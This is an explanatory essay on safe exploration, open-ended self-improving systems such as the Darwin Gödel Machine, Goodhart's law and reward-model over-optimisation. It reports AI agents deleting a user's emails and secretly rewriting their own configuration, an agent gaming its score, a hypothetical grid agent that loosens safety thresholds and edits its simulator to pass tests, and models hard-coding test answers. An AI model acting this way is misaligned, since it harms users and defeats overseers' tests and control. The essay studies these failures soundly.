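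The comparison shows how useful a safe mentor can be, but it is uneven because only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were. Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor, but despite its guarantees, it can still destroy itself while doing what it wrongly believes to be best. For example, a robot that had watched its mentor cross many quiet roads might conclude that railway lines were equally safe to cross.

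One advantage of this approach is that the mentor doesn't have to recognise danger. Other researchers have proposed letting a supervisor block risky actions, but a supervisor may not see that a long, unfamiliar series of actions will end badly. The same person might never carry out that series herself because it is so complicated.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, tried to make the agent's own choices safer too. Their agent ranks possible environments by probability and takes the most probable ones until together they account for more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst of these environments:

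$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of environments it has kept. Suppose the parcel robot finds a shortcut. It is 90 per cent sure that the shortcut is fine, with a value of 0.9, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is fatal, with a value of 0. The usual route is worth 0.6 either way. A robot that maximises expected value takes the shortcut, which is worth 0.81 on average. A pessimistic robot with $\beta = 0.95$ has to consider both possibilities. It compares a worst case of 0 with a worst case of 0.6 and stays on the usual route. With $\beta = 0.8$ it would consider only the more probable environment and take the shortcut.

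An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it too has a mentor. It lets the mentor act if its own worst case is zero, or if the mentor seems likely to beat that worst case by a margin the agent draws at random. As with Mentee, its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and its requests for help become vanishingly rare.

The pessimistic agent also has a safety guarantee, which Cohen and Hutter call the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. If an event $E$ has never happened, the agent will probably never be the one to cause it for the first time. The proof considers, for each $E$, an imaginary environment identical to the true one until $E$ happens, after which every reward is zero forever. Until $E$ happens, both environments produce the same observations, so no evidence can favour the true one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore never rules out the imaginary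 environment, and it avoids any plan that would cause $E$ because the worst case is zero reward from then on. The destruction theorem uses a similar argument, in which an asymptotically optimal agent must act on the possibility of very high reward because it has never ruled that possibility out.

The designers don't have to define $E$ or think of it, so the theorem covers harms to people that nobody foresaw. It also covers unprecedented good events. A pessimistic medical AI would avoid curing a disease for the first time just as it would avoid causing a new one, unless its mentor took the decisive step. This makes it almost the opposite of a novelty-seeking agent. It can still do better than its mentor. If the mentor flips a coin between actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent provably ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

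The guarantee depends on several conditions. People must trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe, and once the event has happened, the guarantee no longer applies to it. The probability that the agent respects a precedent is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability the agent first gave to the true environment, and $c_E$ is how probable it thought the imaginary hell was in comparison. If $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be no more than one in a hundred million. A long period in which only the mentor acts would help, because the agent would then start with more confidence in the true environment. But nobody can compute the agent's choices except when it considers only very simple environments.

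### Recent methods and what they assume

Plaut and colleagues use a simpler rule for asking for help. Before taking an action, their agent finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the same action. If that situation is too different from the present one, the agent asks the mentor what to do. They also measure performance more strictly than the definitions of asymptotic optimality do, by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same start. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the difference counts against the agent at every later step.

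They prove that, over $T$ steps, both the agent's total shortfall and its number of questions grow more slowly than $T$. The agent therefore comes close to the mentor's performance and gradually asks for help less often. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, and the agent doesn't need a danger signal. However, the proof assumes that the agent can perfectly measure how unfamiliar a situation is, which is an unsolved problem for real systems, and that what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones.

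The number of questions is a further obstacle. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the limit on questions grows roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Ignoring constants, a million steps would allow about 32,000 questions when $n = 1$ and about 530,000 when $n = 10$. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so a robot that relied on a camera might have to ask at nearly every step. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but suggest that giving the agent recorded examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

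A method called SOOPER does run on real hardware. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy that is already safe and let the agent experiment around it. A cost signal measures danger, and the agent has a budget $d$ for the total cost of each attempt. Before each action it checks whether

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_t < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, $Q_t$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the agent takes the action and then hands over to the cautious policy, and $\gamma^t$ gives later costs less weight. If the total would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over immediately.

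SOOPER also gives the agent an intrinsic reward for going where its predictions are uncertain, so a designer can keep a bonus for exploration and rely on a separate check to limit the danger. Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice as much reward as the cautious policy and stayed within its safety limit throughout training.

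This success depends on knowing what to measure. A safety limit that counts only collisions with tyres doesn't protect a bystander. The method also requires a safe initial policy and a model that correctly estimates its own uncertainty. Because the limit applies to the average across attempts, individual accidents can still happen. Somebody also has to put the car back at the start after each attempt, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without such resets to future work.

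Other researchers have developed methods for learning without resets, but these have mostly avoided irreversible mistakes or offered no way to measure their effects. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests the methods on eight kinds of robot manipulation task, and lets experimenters make irreversible states more severe and more widespread without changing the difficulty of the goals. As they did so, performance collapsed because the agents became permanently stuck. This supports the warning that methods designed for settings where mistakes can be undone can fail badly when mistakes are permanent.

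Designers can also change an agent's environment so that fewer mistakes are permanent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) considers a language-model agent whose user changes the request halfway through a task. Some of the agent's earlier actions changed nothing, and it can undo others exactly. It can compensate for a third group only with some loss, and it can do nothing about the rest. A better model can't make an action reversible after taking it, so the paper recommends changing the tools or postponing the irreversible steps. For example, an email program could hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. A better planner could still help by leaving irreversible steps until last, if it could identify them.

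## Systems built to produce novelty without end

A parcel robot explores so that it can deliver parcels, and it has little reason to keep exploring once it knows the streets. For other systems, exploration is the whole purpose. Unlike an AI that does one job and stops, an *open-ended system* is intended to keep producing new behaviours or artefacts without a fixed end point, as biological evolution has done for billions of years.

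### Searching without an objective

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested a simple design called *novelty search* on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steers each robot, and the search improves the networks over many generations:

1. Run each robot for a fixed time and record its behaviour, which here means the place where it ends up.
2. Compare that place with those of the other current robots and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared. The robot's score is its average distance from the $k$ nearest of them:

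$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

3. If the score is above a threshold, add the robot to the archive.
4. Breed the next robots from the highest scorers, with small random changes, and repeat.

With $k = 3$, a robot whose nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2 and 3 scores 2. A robot alone in an unvisited corridor, with neighbours at 20, 30 and 40, scores 30. Being near the exit adds nothing to the score. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only to determine when to stop.

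Novelty search can work better than aiming for the exit when the objective is *deceptive*, meaning that steps which seem to bring the goal closer lead to a dead end. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together first to get free. Their harder maze had dead ends close to the exit, and the route out began by leading away from it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit solved it in 3, and choosing robots at random solved it in 4.

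Novelty search depended on the maze being enclosed. When the experimenters removed two outer walls, it succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always score well by wandering into the empty space in a slightly different direction. Rewarding closeness to the exit did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100. The choice of which behaviour to compare also mattered. When the experimenters recorded only the robot's distance from the exit, novelty search solved the enclosed maze in 11 of 40 runs.

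The successful robots typically drove straight through the maze, even though the search that produced them rewarded novelty. So such a search doesn't have to produce a novelty-seeking agent, and the worry about open-ended systems is mostly about what the whole process produces.

### Novel and learnable

Endless difference is cheap, since a random number generator provides it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, therefore require more. They call a system open-ended, from the point of view of some observer, if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The system is novel if

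$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so an observer who stops learning at any point will always find something harder to predict later on. It is learnable if

$$\forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so seeing more of the earlier items always helps with the later ones. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each theory helps with the next. The noisy television fails the first condition, because its later frames are no harder to predict than its earlier ones. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the second.

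Whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on who observes it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as open-ended for human experts, who kept learning from its play and kept losing to its later versions. AdA, an agent trained on a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, was open-ended for about a month before its new abilities began to level off.

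"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" argues that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. Such an AI would by definition beat every human at a wide range of tasks, and humans got good at those tasks by accumulating discoveries. The paper argues that a fixed collection of data can't substitute for this, because people seldom record how they discovered things, and because an observer who had fully modelled the data would find nothing new in the AI's output. The AI would have to propose ideas, test them and learn from the results.

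This is a good argument that a superhuman AI must be able to make discoveries, but a weaker one that it must make them without end, since an AI that beat everyone at every present task and then stopped would still be superhuman. The AI also doesn't have to choose its own problems. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) describe how the language model GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics, although they say that today's agents work only on problems that come from outside.

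The definition also has the odd consequence that an AI would stop being open-ended for people if its discoveries became too difficult for them to learn from, even as it became more capable. Hughes and colleagues accept this and conclude that a system people can't follow would be neither safe nor very useful.

### The case against building them

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, raised many of the safety worries early. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, developed them into a case for putting safety before deployment. Its core is roughly this:

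1. Nobody can predict novel outputs in advance.
2. Safety tests cover only behaviour that the testers already know about.
3. Selecting for difference doesn't favour harmless outputs.
4. So a system that passes its tests may produce something harmful later, and it never runs out of chances to.

The first premise rests on the definition. If later outputs always become harder to predict from the earlier ones alone, no forecast made today can cover all future outputs. But people can often predict the property they care about without predicting the output itself. For example, everyone could predict that AlphaGo's moves would consist of placing stones on a board, even though nobody could predict the moves themselves.

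For the second premise, Sheth and colleagues define $R_t(A)$ as the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from output $A$, and $\epsilon$ as the most harm anyone should accept. Testing fails if there are times $t < t' < t^*$ with

$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

This formula describes the failure but doesn't show that it will happen. For evidence, Sheth and colleagues offer two incidents involving the AI agent OpenClaw. One agent began deleting a user's emails after its memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues present these as precursors, since neither agent was fully open-ended. The first incident isn't really about novelty, because an agent with one small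 job can also lose an instruction.

Experiments on agents that learn from their own experience are more relevant. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that models became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing harmful. Agents also became less safe by relying on memories of past tasks, and a countermeasure didn't fully restore their safety. *SEABench* (2026) tests for the same kind of drift by comparing an agent's safety before and after a series of updates, with no attacker involved. This work supports the claim that a safety test can go out of date, but it doesn't show that the search for novelty causes the drift.

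The third premise is true of pure novelty search, whose score has no term for harm. A robot would score as well for finding a new way to knock over a child as for finding a new way around her. Ecoffet and colleagues add that designers of open-ended systems have only indirect control. A designer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but one who hopes intelligence will emerge from an open-ended search has to guess which pressures will produce it. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control and care about justice. Ecoffet and colleagues regard much of that departure as good, but selection did not guarantee it.

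Ecoffet and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether people can steer such processes, and they consider it inconclusive. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia devastated wildlife and didn't solve the problem they were meant to solve. They suggest copying a search partway through, letting the copies continue with different random choices, and measuring how far apart they end up.

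Selecting for difference doesn't favour harm either, so the danger depends on what the system can produce. The maze robots could only differ in where they stopped. A system that designs molecules could produce poisons, and rewarding it for every kind of difference would tend to push it towards them eventually, whereas a search for a better glue might never produce any.

Two further claims by Sheth and colleagues seem too strong. They say that open-ended systems have no fixed objective, which makes the usual idea of alignment hard to apply. But they adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition, and AlphaGo meets that definition even though its only objective is to win at Go. They also say that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. Their example is OpenClaw's public collection of add-ons, which grew to more than 5,400 within about two months. An audit found 512 vulnerabilities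 in the collection. It clearly grew faster than anyone secured it, but better security might not have made the add-ons less original.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that rewrites its own code. Schmidhuber had earlier imagined a "Gödel machine" that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin version tests each change after making it.

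The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a Python program that gives the model tools and a workflow. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high test scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

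After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The underlying models are now old, so the gains matter more than the final scores. The language model stayed the same, and all the improvement came from the code around it, such as better editing tools and making several attempts and choosing the best. Runs without an archive, which always modified the latest working agent, did worse. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

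The system is less open-ended than its description suggests, because it chooses parents largely by test score and can't change the rule for choosing them. It ran under time limits in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and the archive recorded every change. That record partly addresses Sheth and colleagues' worry that nobody will be able to trace how an open-ended system reached a result. Zhang and colleagues found no malicious behaviour, though they warn that scaled-up versions could be unsafe. They did see an agent raise its score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure. This happened because the system rewarded a flawed measure, which is a danger for any system that pursues a score, open-ended or not.

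In the 2025 system, a fixed procedure turned each agent's test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code that agents can rewrite. Their agents improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots as well as at coding, and invented aids such as a lasting memory and a record of their own performance. What the agents had learned about improving themselves also helped when the experimenters moved them to grading mathematics. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls such systems fully open-ended, but *Hyperagents* states that its results don't yet establish unbounded improvement. Its main experiments kept the tests and the method of choosing parent agents fixed.

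Other researchers are changing those parts too. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how promising its whole line of descendants is. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. This matters for safety because a fixed test is one of the few ways designers can still specify what they want.

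### What the bounds would cost

The simplest bound is for people to supply the problem. Franceschelli and Musolesi think that agents able to reframe problems could help research, but that agents with real interests of their own might choose useless tasks and escape human control. They cite evidence that people are more creative when they find their own problems, so this bound probably prevents some discoveries. But bounds can also help a search. Novelty search did far better inside the walled maze than outside it, because the walls ruled out differences that didn't matter.

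A second proposal uses a model of what people find interesting. Hughes and colleagues recommend using language models, which can pick out tasks or results that seem worth pursuing because they are trained on a great deal of writing about human interests. This keeps the system from filling its archive with trivia. But the model may reject ideas whose value nobody has recognised yet. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that AI researchers failed for many years to see the potential of deep neural networks, and a model of their interests might have rejected the idea. Such a model may also select dangerous ideas, such as a new way to make a virus spread, because many people would find them interesting.

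Sandboxes limit what a system can do while it searches, but in a small world the system eventually runs out of new things to find. AdA levelled off partly because its simulated world wasn't rich enough. Robots that evolve in simulation may also fail in the real world, where the physics differs slightly. Sandboxes are also worse at containing ideas than actions, because if the system designs a poison, the design becomes dangerous once somebody reads it.

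People could also review each generation before the next one starts. This would have been easy with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which produced 80 agents in about two weeks on SWE-bench. It would be much harder with FunSearch, which needed about a million attempts to find a better method of packing items into bins, according to Sheth and colleagues. At one minute per attempt, a reviewer would need more than eight years of full-time work. Sheth and colleagues suggest that automatic monitors that use little compute could check everything and pass only the worrying cases to people. They also suggest limiting how much each output may differ from the last so that reviewers can keep up, which slows the search.

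How much review hinders the search also depends on which agents the reviewers reject. Rejecting every agent that scored worse than its parent would have ended the line that led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best coder. Reviewers who rejected only dangerous agents would have kept that line, but they would have to recognise danger in code that may become harder to understand with every generation.

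## Why pushing a quantity to its extreme goes wrong

One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score without solving the problem its designers cared about. The case against maximisation predicts that such failures will get worse as AI systems get better at finding high scores. It has four premises:

1. A capable AI searches very hard for whatever scores highest on some *proxy*, the measurable quantity that people train it or tell it to increase.
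2. The proxy differs from what people want.
3. A strong search finds the options where the two differ most.
4. Pushing one quantity to an extreme drags other quantities to extremes too.

If all four are true, a strong search can have terrible results even when a weaker search on the same proxy had good ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on how few outages there are and on whether its code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that its code keeps passing. Outages become rarer, but a catastrophic blackout becomes much more likely. This failure requires competence, because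 an agent that acted at random would probably never get its code accepted.

### Goodhart's law

People usually call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of choosing basketball players by height. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of the law, and basketball can illustrate them all:

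- *Regressional*: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for noise. The tallest applicants are good players on average, but not as good as their height suggests.
- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not far outside it. The very tallest people in the world often have growth disorders that make it hard to run.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Successful teams tend to have large stadiums, but a larger stadium won't make a bad team win.
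- *Adversarial*: someone who knows about the proxy manipulates it. An applicant who has heard how the coach chooses players comes to the trial in thick-soled shoes.

### How much of a high score is real

The regressional form is the easiest to calculate. Let an option's score be $U = V + X$, where $V$ is its true value and $X$ is an error that doesn't depend on $V$. Both have a mean of zero. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, then

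$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = x] = \frac{x}{2}$$

This follows from symmetry. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average they contribute equally to the score, and their contributions add up to $x$. For normal distributions with unequal variances, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = x] = x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

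so if the error has three times the variance of the value, only a quarter of a high score is real.

More search still helps in this case, although the gap between score and true value grows. If $V$ and $X$ both have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring of 1,000 options has an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3. With a million options, these averages rise to about 6.9 and 3.4.

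This can change if the error is *heavy-tailed*, which means that its probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-cx}$. Suppose half of a company's job applicants are good ($V = 1$) and half are bad ($V = -1$). The errors in their test scores are symmetric around zero, and the probability of an error above $x$ is proportional to $1/x^3$ once $x$ is at least 2. To score $t$ or more, a good applicant needs an error of at least $t-1$ and a bad one needs at least $t+1$. The average true value of those who reach $t$ is therefore

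$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \frac{(t-1)^{-3}-(t+1)^{-3}}{(t-1)^{-3}+(t+1)^{-3}}$$

The average is 0.78 for $t=3$, 0.29 for $t=10$ and 0.03 for $t=100$. Requiring a score of 3 works well for the company, but requiring 100 is hardly better than hiring at random. A score of 100 must come from a huge error, perhaps a fault in the marking software, and such faults help bad applicants almost as often as good ones. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average would be 0.997 at $t=3$ and would keep approaching 1 as $t$ increases.

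Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

"Sufficiently lighter" means that $t^p\,P(V>t)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero for some $p > 1$. If the error's tail is light enough instead, and the true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit as $t$ rises. The result depends on how the two tails compare. The symmetry argument does not require normality, so when value and error share the same heavy-tailed distribution, the expected true value is still half of a high score.

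An independent heavy-tailed error makes a strong search useless, since the expected value only falls back to the average. A search can do worse than that when the error depends on the option's value. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model produces one of three responses:

| Response | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Proxy score |
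|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In the model's ordinary output, responses with higher proxy scores tend to be more acceptable, so a designer who checked a sample would probably conclude that the proxy works. But if the model writes $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the average acceptability of the response it keeps is 0.74 for $n=1$, 0.84 for $n=4$, and only 0.47 for $n=100$, because 100 responses usually include response C.

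A proxy can also be wrong without doing harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy adds the same constant to every true score, it still ranks all the options correctly. So the second premise isn't enough by itself. The errors also have to favour bad options that a search can reach.

### Goals that leave something out

The fourth premise concerns quantities that the proxy doesn't mention. Suppose a landowner has ten fields and cares about both wheat and woodland, with utility $\sqrt{w}+\sqrt{d}$ for $w$ fields of wheat and $d$ of woodland. She starts with one field of wheat and nine of woodland, for a utility of 4, and tells an AI to grow as much wheat as possible. As the AI replaces woodland with wheat, her utility rises to 4.47 at five fields of each, then falls to 3.16 when all ten fields are wheat.

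*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of this problem. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited and the AI's proxy objective includes only some of the attributes. If the AI's changes to the world settle into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum.

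That may not be a disaster. The landowner lost about a fifth of her utility, because woodland can't fall below zero fields. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation eventually pushes utility below any level $u$ you care to name, under two conditions:

- For every utility level, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
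- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on $u$.

The result holds whichever search method the AI uses. If the compactness condition fails, an AI can fully optimise some incomplete proxy without disastrous results for people. The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster would happen, and it applies to proxies that leave out an attribute entirely, not to those that give an attribute slightly the wrong weight.

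People can also avoid this problem in two ways. The first is to have the AI hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain, but this is hard when the attributes are a long list of things nobody has written down. The second is to keep changing the proxy. For example, the landowner could ask for no more wheat after the fifth field. Changing the proxy works only if the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from updating its goal.

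Designers might hope to avoid omissions by describing what they want in enough detail. Marklund and colleagues calculate how much detail that takes when the AI is very capable and its reward depends only on outcomes. Let $v$ be the lowest average result that people would consider safe, on a scale where the best is 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be roughly what a capable agent achieves for people while it pursues a random goal. Let $p$ be the probability that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome, for whichever outcome makes this highest. The designers must then supply at least

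$$\frac{1}{p}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big)$$

bits of information about their preferences, where $\mathrm{Bern}(v)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $v$. If $v = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the divergence is about 4 bits. With $p$ at one in a million, the designers need 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy. With $p$ at one in a billion billion, they need about 500,000 terabytes.

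Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to be closer to the second figure. But their theorem relies on the assumption that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other outcome. They relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members are equally good, and argue that the required number is still enormous. People and neural networks generalise more flexibly than that, so the true number could be much smaller.

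A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something that is useful as a means to the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that gets a large reward for reaching its terminal goal but must then wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 points and each attempt takes 10,000 steps, which averages 0.1 points a step. If the designer also gives 50 points for every step spent at an instrumental goal along the way, a maximiser will stay there forever. A curiosity bonus is this kind of reward when designers add it because information is useful. An AI farmer with a large enough bonus would keep testing soil and never plant anything.

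### Over-optimised reward models

Companies often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and predicts which response they would prefer. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when training optimises too strongly for such a proxy for human preferences. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, optimised responses to score highly on the proxies, and tracked how the gold model scored those responses.

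They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point by $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence between its new and old output. When the model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the best, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and with reinforcement learning it follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. Both curves rise and then fall. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores held up for longer. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but it reached its peak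 at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, since a purely regressional error would only have slowed the rise. For example, a reward model trained on data without absurdly long answers may have learned that longer answers are better. Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy tails and found that the scores were mostly close to a normal distribution. They therefore think the decline happens because error and value aren't independent, as with response C.

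Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same curve with newer training methods in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). They trained small language models on medical and scientific questions, using scores from GPT-4o mini, a cheap model that graded each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model whose grades played no part in training, also graded answers to separate test questions. In the medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72 per cent. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in a judge couldn't produce this pattern, because it would only shift the whole curve up or down. Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the 22-point fall to about 16 points.

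Performance can start to decline very early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model being trained on legal questions learned to avoid committing to an answer. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its proxy score rose while its accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The test had only 84 questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but performance got worse on all 16 types of task.

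More data about people's preferences helps, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data and $K$ is the divergence that the designer allows. To double a gain limited by data, the designer needs about $M^4$ comparisons, so a thousand would have to become a trillion. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this formula fitted the peak scores well, although $\log M$ without the square root did almost as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow only as fast as $\log M$, because optimising harder than the data can support risks a decline.

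These studies deliberately kept optimising past the peak. Finished models vary widely in how often they exploit a flawed score. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rate ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### Whether a trained agent pursues its reward

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects the first premise as a description of trained agents. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and needn't become something the agent wants. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses to get the reward without doing the task rather than do the task unrewarded. For example, if trainers rewarded an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimiser would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward without eating.

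Language models often cheat on tests. Alex Turner argues on his website, TurnTrout, that they are nearly always gaming the specification, for instance by writing a test's expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. He doesn't take this as evidence that they want reward itself, since an agent that did might rewrite the code that computes the reward. When Anthropic tried to lead Claude towards doing this in gradual steps, Claude did it in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

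Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments, which assumed that an agent wouldn't know about reward early in training, when its goals are forming. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He has also added a note that the essay concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model for planning ahead. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions a broader disagreement from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

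Turner is probably right that reward doesn't automatically become an agent's goal, but over-optimisation can happen even when it doesn't. Yang and colleagues' medical model didn't need a high score as its goal, because the training process compared its responses and strengthened the ones that scored well. Turner's objection is stronger against the power-grid scenario, where the agent itself has to keep looking for ways to reduce outages. Even there, an agent might do so simply because its operators told it to minimise them.

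### Whether capable agents must be maximisers

Some people think the first premise follows from capability alone. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit it prefers. A trader can repeat these swaps until the agent has no money left. *Coherence theorems* show more generally that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions, which rule out losses like this, acts as though it maximises the expected value of some utility function. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* lists the main posts in the dispute over what this implies, including Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.

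Elliott Thornley's reply, *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes the completeness condition, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. But a student may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none if the law firm offers an extra thousand pounds, so she wasn't exactly indifferent to begin with. An agent like her can avoid sure losses by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. Some readers answered that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly.

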